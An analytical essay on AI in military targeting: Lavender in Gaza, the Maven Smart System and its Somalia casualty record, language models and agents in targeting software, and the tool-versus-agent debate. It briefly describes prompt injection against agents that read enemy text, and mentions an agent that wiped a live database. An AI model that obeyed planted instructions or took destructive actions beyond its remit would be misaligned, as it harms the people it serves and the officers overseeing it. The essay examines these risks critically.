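
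The remaining check, confirming that a target was male, could not catch men whom Lavender had marked by mistake, such as a rescue worker or someone with the same name as a fighter. It could only catch wrongly marked women, for instance one who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If all 3,700 wrongly marked people were men, the check would find none of them.

If an officer's orders don't require him to look at other evidence, he can approve a bad target without being biased toward the machine's output. People often explain this kind of failure by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, which may have contributed here.

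None of these changes required Lavender to become more intelligent, and the military's other tools had obvious limits. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, or watermelon, as code for a bomb. An internal audit found that the system for sorting intercepted conversations couldn't tell when people meant the fruit, according to Washington Post sources cited in The Jerusalem Post. The Jerusalem Post report also described a dispute among senior officers over the quality of the intelligence that AI gathered and whether its recommendations got enough scrutiny.

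### Did the machine or the policy drive the killing?

Abraham's first article reported that thousands of Palestinians died "because of the AI program's decisions". His later account with Szor put much more weight on orders and policy and described the killing of civilians as intentional.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) tries to combine the two explanations by arguing that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the beginning and that AI gave them the means. His main example is a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When Halevi said the army didn't have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

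By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is roughly 430 a day, compared with fewer than 150 in 2014, but the first two of those 35 days had averaged 750. The figures suggest that the army found enough new targets to keep up a very high rate, and AI probably helped with that. They don't show that AI raised the rate above what existing target lists had allowed. They also cover all targets, most of which may have had nothing to do with Lavender.

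Ben Daniel goes further, claiming that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. This is hard to accept, because air forces destroyed entire cities in the Second World War without computers to choose targets, and Netanyahu's reported answer to the shortage of targets was to bomb without them. Ben Daniel's better argument is that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. A commander can approve each strike on its own terms, and no single approval shows the scale of the bombardment.

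Defenders of the technology expect the opposite. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that finding enemy capabilities faster makes wars shorter and reduces casualties. The military said its tools had minimised collateral damage. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, said software can compare directions of attack so that a blast faces open ground instead of a neighbouring house. According to the same article, the military and its critics agree that officers estimated civilian deaths beforehand, but disagree about the limits and how reliable the estimates were.

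A rough calculation shows that the commanders' limit on civilian deaths affects the result far more than the classifier's accuracy. If there are 100 strikes on supposed junior members, with a 10% error rate and a limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike, the rules permit the deaths of up to 2,000 bystanders, plus the ten men the software wrongly marked. A perfect classifier would remove the ten mistaken strikes and lower the maximum from 2,010 to 1,800. Keeping the flawed classifier but cutting the limit to five would lower it to 510. These figures are maximums, and actual deaths may have been well below them.

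*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, implies that about five civilians died for every fighter killed. Netanyahu had put the ratio at about one to one. The figure covers the whole war, including ground fighting and strikes on buildings, so it can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate. Even if every name on the list were correct, bombing those people at home with their families could produce such a ratio.

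The evidence therefore favours policy as the main cause. People decided that junior members were worth bombing at home, how many others could die with them, and how little checking was enough. Lavender made one part of that policy practical by supplying names almost at once. Analysts working by hand could not have investigated tens of thousands of junior members in a few weeks. In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200 had published a book under a pen name calling for a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Lavender already existed when the government demanded more targets in October 2023, so the army had a quick way to produce them.

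## Maven: how an image-recognition project spread across the US military

In 2017, the US military was filming far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software review some of it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, illustrates the scale with satellite images. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Cameron Stanley, a former head of Maven who is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*.

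Maven's first models looked for objects such as vehicles and people in the video. This task was as narrow as SKYNET's, although the input was images instead of phone records.

Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir replaced it and became the main contractor for the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows the models' detections on a map alongside data from many other sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The name "Maven" now covers the whole program, including the detection models, but most of the growth since 2020 has been in the platform.

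### One target on the screen

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher mounted on a truck. Based on CSIS's description and a demonstration that Stanley gave in March 2026, the launcher would pass through the platform roughly like this:

1. **Detection.** A computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen.
2. **Checking.** An analyst confirms or corrects the model's label, and can look at radar, satellite images or intelligence reports for the same place without leaving the map.
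3. **Listing.** With a few clicks, the user moves the detection into a workflow for handling targets.
4. **Choosing a weapon.** An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, using details such as distance, fuel and the time each would need to strike.
5. **Ordering the strike.** An officer picks an option and approves it. If the option is Army artillery, the platform sends the target's details and the order to fire straight to the artillery's own computer system.
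6. **Assessment.** The user watches the result through the same video feeds.

Stanley said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

No step in this chain requires a model that understands the situation. The ranking algorithm needs the target's location and the kind of weapon that would destroy it, but not confirmation that the target is a rocket launcher. If the truck is carrying drainage pipes but the detector labels it a launcher, the algorithm will still rank the weapons correctly and the order will reach the right guns. The analyst in step 2 is the main protection against this mistake.

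Joining the steps could make such mistakes rarer or more common. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that when planners keep targets in spreadsheets and slides, different headquarters can end up with different versions, which risks killing civilians or friendly troops. A shared platform removes that danger, but it also removes some of the delays during which a person copying the data might have noticed something wrong.

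A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war in the Middle East, and complained that people who watched Stanley's demonstration had concluded it was. The demonstration does make the approval look like one more click, but it can't show how much thought goes into that approval, which depends on the officers and their orders.

### How the platform spread

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Within two years, the corps had made it central to its targeting. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users doubled between January and September 2026. NATO has a version that runs on its own servers and, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, can now use it for both exercises and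 real missions.

| Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | First test by the XVIII Airborne Corps | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
| 2024 | US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, draws on 179 data sources | CSIS |
| May 2024 | Five-year contract worth up to $480 million, at first for five major commands | DefenseScoop |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 users; contract limit raised to nearly $1.3 billion | CSIS, DefenseScoop |
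| January 2026 | About 50,000 users | Harper |
| March 2026 | Pentagon leaders order permanent program status by the end of September | DefenseScoop |
| June 2026 | NATO's version becomes fully operational | Rozouvan |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 users | Harper |

Permanent status, which the Pentagon calls "program of record" status, gives the platform a stable place in the defence budget. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the platform and a related system for managing battles.

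These figures measure adoption, and growing from 20,000 users to 100,000 doesn't make any of the models more capable. Many of the new users may never work on targeting, since the Pentagon has also been giving access to organisations such as the National Guard Bureau.

### The claims about speed and accuracy

Maven's supporters most often cite exercises in which about 20 people from the XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Researchers from Georgetown University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the corps's work, so the claim doesn't rest only on the contractor's word. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the smaller team also had the benefit of two decades of improvements in sensors and communications. The comparison also measures only how much work the teams did, so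 it doesn't show how often either team chose the wrong target.

Maven was used on a much larger scale in the 2026 Iran war. CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, ten times what was possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes.

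The first day's total of 1,000 targets probably exaggerates how quickly Maven finds targets. Armed forces usually build a list of targets before a planned war, so officers may have examined many of these weeks earlier. The average of 340 a day over more than five weeks is better evidence that the platform helps a military sustain a fast pace. But the Israeli military, which did not use Maven, reported a faster average of about 430 targets a day in the first weeks of the Gaza war.

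The evidence that the platform improves accuracy is much weaker. CSIS states that it can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. Accuracy could plausibly improve, because an analyst who can compare a drone's video with radar in a few seconds is more likely to do so, and the platform can show where civilians are on the same map as the target. But an army may use the time it saves to attack more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. To tell whether accuracy has improved, one would need to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, under the same rules.

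### What happened in Somalia

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's detection models in December 2017. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, had been tracking US strikes there since 2007. In November 2026, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, used its records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The Intercept published the study jointly as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows of this table give the figures as set out in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row follows from them:

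| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

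The change in the share of harmful strikes is weak evidence by itself. The shares are one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, and one in five of 153, or about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. By the end of March 2017, President Donald Trump had reportedly signed a directive declaring parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept reported in 2020 that this removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. According to The War Horse, Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, said the old standard had called for more evidence, including informants, video and intercepted communications. Thomas Waldhauser, then the top US commander for Africa, said the looser rules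 let his forces attack targets faster. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported that attacks tripled almost immediately.

The same newspaper quoted a man who had worked on strikes in both Afghanistan and Africa. He said that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, such as confirming that no civilians were present, and that the requirements in Africa were lower. Shabibi adds that lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes and that the military was using more private contractors.

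All of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one, with or without Maven. The "before" period also includes about eight months under the looser rules, so it doesn't reflect the old system alone. A better test would compare those eight months with the period after Maven arrived, because the looser rules applied to both. That comparison still couldn't separate the strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

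Shabibi acknowledges these limits. His main finding is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to people who claim that it did, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. It might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures that could help determine whether Maven increased or reduced harm.

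Official casualty figures are not enough to settle this either. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that relaxed targeting standards may lead the military to count more of the civilians it kills as combatants.

The evidence that the early models were poor is stronger. *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that they detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known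 wars. This suggests that the military tested an immature tool where mistakes would attract less attention.

One of the worst reported cases took place in Syria, and a better detector wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The strike killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

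If Barakat's account is true, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating a vehicle near the raid as a threat. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. More sensitive detection can therefore increase civilian deaths if people don't also get better at telling who is in a vehicle.

### From targets to ammunition and budgets

The Pentagon is now extending the platform well beyond targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* lists logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data among the new uses. Stanley said the platform had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Iran war was one reason for the change, because it exposed the need to plan operations around the munitions that would be available over the following 90 days.

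Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine how this could work for artillery ammunition. Planners first forecast how much each unit will need, then find out how much it has, draw up an order, and arrange delivery along routes that are safe and passable. The platform already holds the list of targets, which is most of what the forecast requires. If it also had live data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve.

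Their second example is air strike planning, which takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the first flight. Planners have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft and a crew, and often with refuelling planes and escorts. Software could do much of this matching the way delivery companies schedule parcels, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco don't expect it to replace the planners' judgement.

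The main obstacle in both examples is getting the data. Units keep much of it in their own spreadsheets and slides, and their ammunition reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Someone has to persuade each unit to share its records and put them into a form the software can use. The Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services has run into similar trouble. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide that plan.

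This expansion is a clear case of mission creep in a system's functions, since a project for labelling objects in video may soon help decide what the military buys. It may do a lot of good if the platform gets shells to the right place or finds an error in a budget, and the Pentagon has announced these plans publicly. With Lavender, by contrast, the officers described an army that widened the set of people it was willing to bomb.

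New functions can still affect targeting indirectly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply also gets faster. A shortage of shells limits how many targets an army can strike, so better logistics can let it strike more without any change to the rules for strikes.

The military also becomes more dependent on the platform as it retires the older systems. When it fell out with Anthropic, the only supplier of the platform's language models, it learned how hard it can be to replace even one component.

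Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe this kind of growth as a cycle. More data makes the tools more useful, better tools make the data easier to explore, and users then ask for still more data. People drive the cycle with their requests and do the work of connecting each new source, even though the software can appear to expand by itself.

### Do many narrow parts add up to general intelligence?

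A platform that finds launchers, ranks weapons, orders shells and tracks budgets does many unrelated things. Would it eventually become generally intelligent if the Pentagon kept adding functions, even if each part stayed narrow?

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-developed argument that something like this could happen. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed looking at the services that AI systems provide instead of picturing general AI as a single mind. A service is any task that a system performs for a user or another system, such as translating a sentence or designing an aircraft.

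Drexler's argument begins with how people work together to do things that no individual could. A chemical company employs chemists, engineers, accountants and salespeople, who learn their skills separately, and managers who coordinate them without mastering every field. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, with broad services calling on narrower ones.

A large collection of services will still fail at any task that nobody has built a service for, though, so size alone doesn't make it a general intelligence. Drexler held that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. But developing a capability is also a task that software could perform as a service. He concluded that once a collection includes services that can build whatever other services it lacks, the collection as a whole is a general intelligence. He wrote "Automated service development is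 general intelligence" in his slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*.

He also sketched how such a collection could direct each request to the right part. Software can represent every task and every service as a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar things get similar vectors. It can then send a task *t* to the service *s* with the highest cosine similarity:

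similarity = (t · s) ÷ (|t| × |s|)

Here t · s means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |t| and |s| are the vectors' lengths. Suppose the first number represents how much a task involves images and the second how much it involves text. A request to find trucks in a photograph might be (0.9, 0.1), a vehicle detector (1, 0) and a translation program (0, 1). The request's similarity is 0.99 with the detector and 0.11 with the translation program, so the software sends it to the detector. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector. If no existing program is close enough to a request, the software passes the request to a service that develops a new program, which makes the first use slower and more expensive.

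On Drexler's account, a platform like Maven will get broader as people add parts, but will become general only when it can produce new parts for unfamiliar tasks without human developers. Maven's range of uses keeps growing in this way, and it coordinates its narrow components well enough to carry a target from a video feed to an artillery unit.

Maven mostly depends on people to extend it to new tasks. NATO's version gained more than 50 applications in 2025, but people presumably decided what each one should do. The XVIII Airborne Corps made progress by having soldiers work alongside software engineers. If shells were running short, the platform wouldn't detect the problem and learn logistics by itself. Officers would have to identify the shortage, obtain the data and define the steps.

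Maven and its engineers together can already develop new capabilities without any obvious limit, but so could the Pentagon before it had computers. That generality comes from the engineers, and it would disappear if they stopped working on the platform.

This could change if the Pentagon automated the engineers' work. Palantir already offers a tool for building functions on top of a language model without writing code, and CSIS thinks the government may use AI to write some of the platform's software, though this is unconfirmed. If such tools could find a gap in Maven's abilities, write the missing component, test it and put it into use, Maven would come much closer to Drexler's description. But the new ability would come from the added language model, and the detectors and ranking algorithms would stay as narrow as before.

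Joining specialised services may also not be enough for every kind of task. Drexler thought that knowledge falls naturally into clusters, so whoever coordinates the specialists needs only a little of what each one knows. This seems right for delivering ammunition, since the software that plans a truck's route doesn't need to know what the shells will hit, but less right for deciding whether a vehicle is a threat. In Barisha, it would have helped to know about the raid, the local roads and the hours when farm workers go home, and to see how these facts bore on one another. Connecting a vehicle detector to a weapon-ranking algorithm doesn't produce that judgement.

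Drexler's forecast has also proved only partly right. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He expected breadth to come from combining parts, but single large language models now have some of that breadth. This counts against his prediction of how general AI would be built more than against his definition of it. It doesn't affect his point that systems offering advanced problem-solving need not be minds.

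Drexler was more hopeful about human control. He expected people to hand fast tactical decisions to machines, such as when to launch a defensive missile, but to keep strategic decisions for themselves. A system good enough to make an excellent decision could instead offer a leader several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could still make "a quick, gut choice" among them. Maven's ranked list of weapons gives officers a similar set of options. But Drexler was thinking of leaders who face a few major decisions, usually have time to deliberate, and have only good options to choose from. Officers who approve hundreds of strikes a day have much less time for each, and all their options are bad if the detector has mislabelled the target.

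## Language models and agents inside targeting software

The software that finds vehicles in Maven's drone video and the algorithm that ranks weapons each do one narrow task. Palantir also connected a large language model to the platform, and a single model of this kind can summarise an intercepted message, compare two supply routes and draft an order. The first language model it used was Claude. According to CSIS, Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. Claude supplied Maven's language functions until the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over contract terms in 2026.

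### What the language model does

In Maven, the language model works alongside the vision model. Palantir's demonstrations and interviews with former officials suggest that a typical use goes roughly like this:

1. **Mark.** The vision model finds objects in the video, and the platform stores each one's label, place and time.
2. **Ask.** An analyst types a question in plain English, such as which rocket launchers have moved at night this week.
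3. **Search.** The language model looks through the stored detections, intelligence reports and any documents the analyst has uploaded.
4. **Connect.** It looks for patterns over time, for instance launchers that return to the same place.
5. **Draft.** It writes an answer or a set of possible actions, which the analyst can edit, reject or carry forward into planning.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Katrina Manson for her book on Maven that language models can absorb thousands of detections in this way and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Interpreting intent is much harder than searching a database. It is also harder to check, because an analyst can't confirm an intention by opening a video, as they could with the presence of a launcher.

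The language model works from the vision model's labels, so it can build on that model's mistakes. Suppose the vision model labels a truck full of drainage pipes as a launcher on four nights in a row. The language model may then report that a launcher visits the same farm every night, which makes a repeated labeling error look like evidence of a military routine. But if it also processes a local news story about irrigation work at the farm, it might flag the conflict, which the vision model could not do.

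Language models in targeting software do some administrative work. One Maven tool uses a language model to search the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with its allies, a process that CSIS calls notoriously slow.

News reports have linked Claude to the Iran war, through Maven, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, through another Palantir system. The reports don't establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Claude's role as summarising information and says it cannot fire a weapon.

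### How much faster?

The best-known estimate is that language models increase the speed of targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. It comes from an anonymous NGA official quoted in Manson's book. The NGA managed part of Maven, so the official was probably well informed but also had an interest in its success. Nobody has published the measurements behind the estimate, and it is unclear which parts of the targeting process it covers.

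That matters because a model can speed up reading and writing without speeding up anything else. If people spend a share *h* of the time on checks that stay the same, and the model does the rest *k* times faster, the whole process gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k).

If a target takes 50 minutes of reading and drafting and ten minutes for an officer's check, a model that does the reading and drafting five times faster cuts that part to ten minutes. The total falls from 60 minutes to 20, so the whole job is three times faster. To make it five times faster, the staff would have to finish in 12 minutes, which would leave the officer two minutes for the check. A fivefold gain for the whole process would therefore be hard to achieve without shortening the checks, unless they took very little of the time to begin with.

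Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a much larger claim. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports him as saying that 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks to plan, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If those 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent four hours on each strike, while the single planner spends about 14 seconds. That could be enough time to match a target that others have already examined with an aircraft, but it is too short to examine the target again. Sankar sells the software. His comparison also covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from language models.

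### Which models Maven uses now

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who said Claude "has a soul", told reporters in September 2026 that all the work on Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as adding that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In October, Sankar gave a longer list of suppliers, but for the department as a whole. Together, their statements support the following:

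| Model | Evidence that Maven uses it |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Maven used it until 2026; Michael says the work has moved elsewhere |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Michael says Maven's users have tried newer versions and prefer them |
| Grok (xAI) | Michael says Maven's users find it faster |
| Google's models | Sankar says the department uses them, without mentioning Maven |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) and other open-weight models | Sankar says the department uses them, without mentioning Maven |

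Maven therefore almost certainly runs on models from OpenAI and xAI, and possibly on others. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, also describes Maven's intelligence analysis moving from Claude to other models. The Pentagon has not published a list of models or versions.

Sankar said that the switch had no operational impact. This is surprising, since Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and Michael has said that he couldn't easily turn other models on. The replacements may well be better but still cause trouble at first. Scientific American points out that every model fails in its own ways, which operators learn by trial and error over months. An officer who has learned when to distrust Claude therefore has to learn this again for Grok.

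Sankar also said that people who build applications choose which models to use, so two headquarters could ask the same question about the same evidence and get different answers. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recommends that armies record which model and version produced each output, and be able to go back to an earlier version. Without these records, an investigator couldn't easily find out why a bad recommendation looked convincing at the time.

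### From answering questions to acting

An agent is a model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for Brazil's armed forces, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues explain that until about 2022 a language model took an input and returned one output, whereas an agent works in a loop. The agent chooses a step, takes it and uses the result to choose the next one, until it reaches the goal or needs a person.

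An officer might tell an agent to watch for launchers within range of an airfield. When the vision model marks one, the agent searches for earlier detections nearby, opens two intelligence reports, runs the weapon-ranking algorithm and drafts three options. The agent may use the same language model that answered questions the day before, but this time nobody has asked about this particular launcher or chosen which reports to open.

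An agent has more chances to make a mistake when a task has more steps. If it gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, that is about 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents that did well on short tasks became much less reliable on long ones.

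An agent that reads text is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text, hoping the model will follow them. Such an attack can give the agent a new task, whereas a painted decoy can only make a vision model detect a tank that isn't there. Braga and colleagues cite tests on groups of cooperating agents in which attacks of this general kind succeeded up to 100% of the time when the designers had left out safeguards. Intelligence work seems especially exposed because much of what an agent would read comes from the enemy.

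To address these dangers, their design limits each agent to certain data and tools, and requires a person to approve any recommendation before it affects a weapon. They haven't built a prototype. Also, the person approves a recommendation only after the agent has decided what to look for and what to leave out.

### Target options within seconds

The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced a system of this kind in June 2026. Its press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the system with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

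The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It promises rigorous testing but gives no results or error rates.

Whether the agents select targets depends on the meaning of "select". Military staff normally start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it down. If agents find 200 possible targets and show a commander the best three, the commander selects one, but software has already rejected 197. The department's statement is true if selecting means making the final choice, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that people do all the narrowing. How much the agents discard is unknown. A commander who could easily open the full list would have more control than one who saw only three options.

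Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reported several doubts about the plan. The most technical came from Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP, who wrote in July 2025 that language models can't reliably do some tasks because they are too complex. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token it produces. The time-hierarchy theorem shows that, for a given limit on computing steps, some problems need more steps to solve. If a task needs more steps than the model can perform, the model will still produce an answer, but it will often be wrong.

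Planning can get this complicated quickly. A drone can visit 20 sites in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, far too many for a language model to compare on its own. But an agent can run a route-planning program, just as Maven runs a separate algorithm to rank weapons. Sikka's argument is therefore stronger against a language model working alone than against an agent with good tools. It also doesn't address the most important mistake in targeting, which is misidentifying a target. If an agent mistakes a truck of pipes for a launcher, it lacks information about the truck, and extra computing steps won't supply it.

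Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, worried instead that people were underestimating agents. He told Defense One that he had seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He thought the danger was a confident agent with no limits, no records and no person responsible for its decisions, and he mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

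A Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but said that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. That warning is the most worrying of the three comments, because Pashkov's remedies only work if somebody knows which agents exist.

### The argument over tools and agents

People argued about whether AI should act or only advise long before language models could do either well. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this distinction. He defined a tool as an AI that works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, and an agent as one that also carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google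 Maps, which finds a route far better than most people can but does not drive the car. He thought that even a very powerful AI could work this way, and that it would avoid many of the dangers of one that pursued goals by itself.

Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first. Language models spent years only answering questions, and Maven's ranked list of weapons works much like a navigation app's list of routes. His hope that this would keep people safe has been less justified in targeting. Lavender was a tool by his definition, since it calculated and displayed scores, and officers used those scores to approve the bombing of family homes. Knowing that a targeting system only advises is therefore weak reassurance. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, because he was writing about AI that escapes human control, and Lavender did not.

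Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Google Maps is an unusually easy case, because drivers mostly want a short journey and can judge the suggested route for themselves. He argued that a plan for a complicated problem has too many consequences to display, so the program has to pick out the ones its user would care about. To do this well, it needs a good model of what people value. A program with a poor model could recommend a disastrous plan and leave out the disaster, without any intention to deceive.

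Agent Network raises this problem because it promises clear options within seconds. A commander who reads three short options won't learn about a clinic next to the target unless the agent includes it. Armies have an advantage over the user Yudkowsky imagined, because they already know much of what they need to see. They could require every option to list nearby civilians, the age of the intelligence and the strongest evidence that the target is wrong. Such a list wouldn't cover everything, but it would make advice about a strike safer than advice about an open-ended problem. Yudkowsky's deeper fear was of a planner so much more capable than its users that they couldn't evaluate its advice at all, and the use of Maven hasn't tested that.

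In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will turn AI tools into agents even if tools are safer. A system that has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive, he argued, so its owners will lose to competitors who let theirs act. He also argued that agents become more capable because they can choose which information to gather, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

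The economic argument has generally held up well. Companies connected language models to tools within a few years of releasing them as chatbots, and the Pentagon now advertises Agent Network mainly for its speed. Much of the pressure to use AI comes from users and their bosses. One official told Vincent that staff must run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform didn't let the official build agents. A military task force had been teaching sailors to build agents that July.

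Competitive pressure isn't equally strong at every step, though. If planning an air strike takes 72 hours, getting the options an hour earlier saves little. If the target is a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, saving a few minutes could decide whether the strike happens. By Gwern's argument, the pressure to remove human approval should therefore be strongest where targets are mobile and time is short. So far, the Pentagon has kept that approval in Agent Network, at least officially. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a study that the Pentagon's AI office paid for, Jensen finds that small staffs with agents produce better options faster than large traditional ones, but still wants people to verify recommendations and take over if the networks fail.

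His argument about learning works less well for targeting. An agent that writes software learns from experience because the program either runs or fails. After an air strike, there is often no reliable record of whether the target was correct. In Somalia, for instance, the US military has confirmed only a small fraction of the civilian deaths that Airwars estimates. An agent trained on the official record would learn that nearly all its targets had been correct, and more experience would increase its confidence but not its accuracy.

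### What agents can do, and where they fail

Many technology companies report that AI agents now do most of their software development, with human engineers overseeing them, according to CSIS. Pashkov writes that agents also do customer support and back-office work in finance and healthcare. An army that wants software to read every battlefield report can reasonably expect these agents to handle the volume.

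Accuracy is harder because an agent can't run a program to check whether a man in a truck is a fighter, the way it can test its own code.

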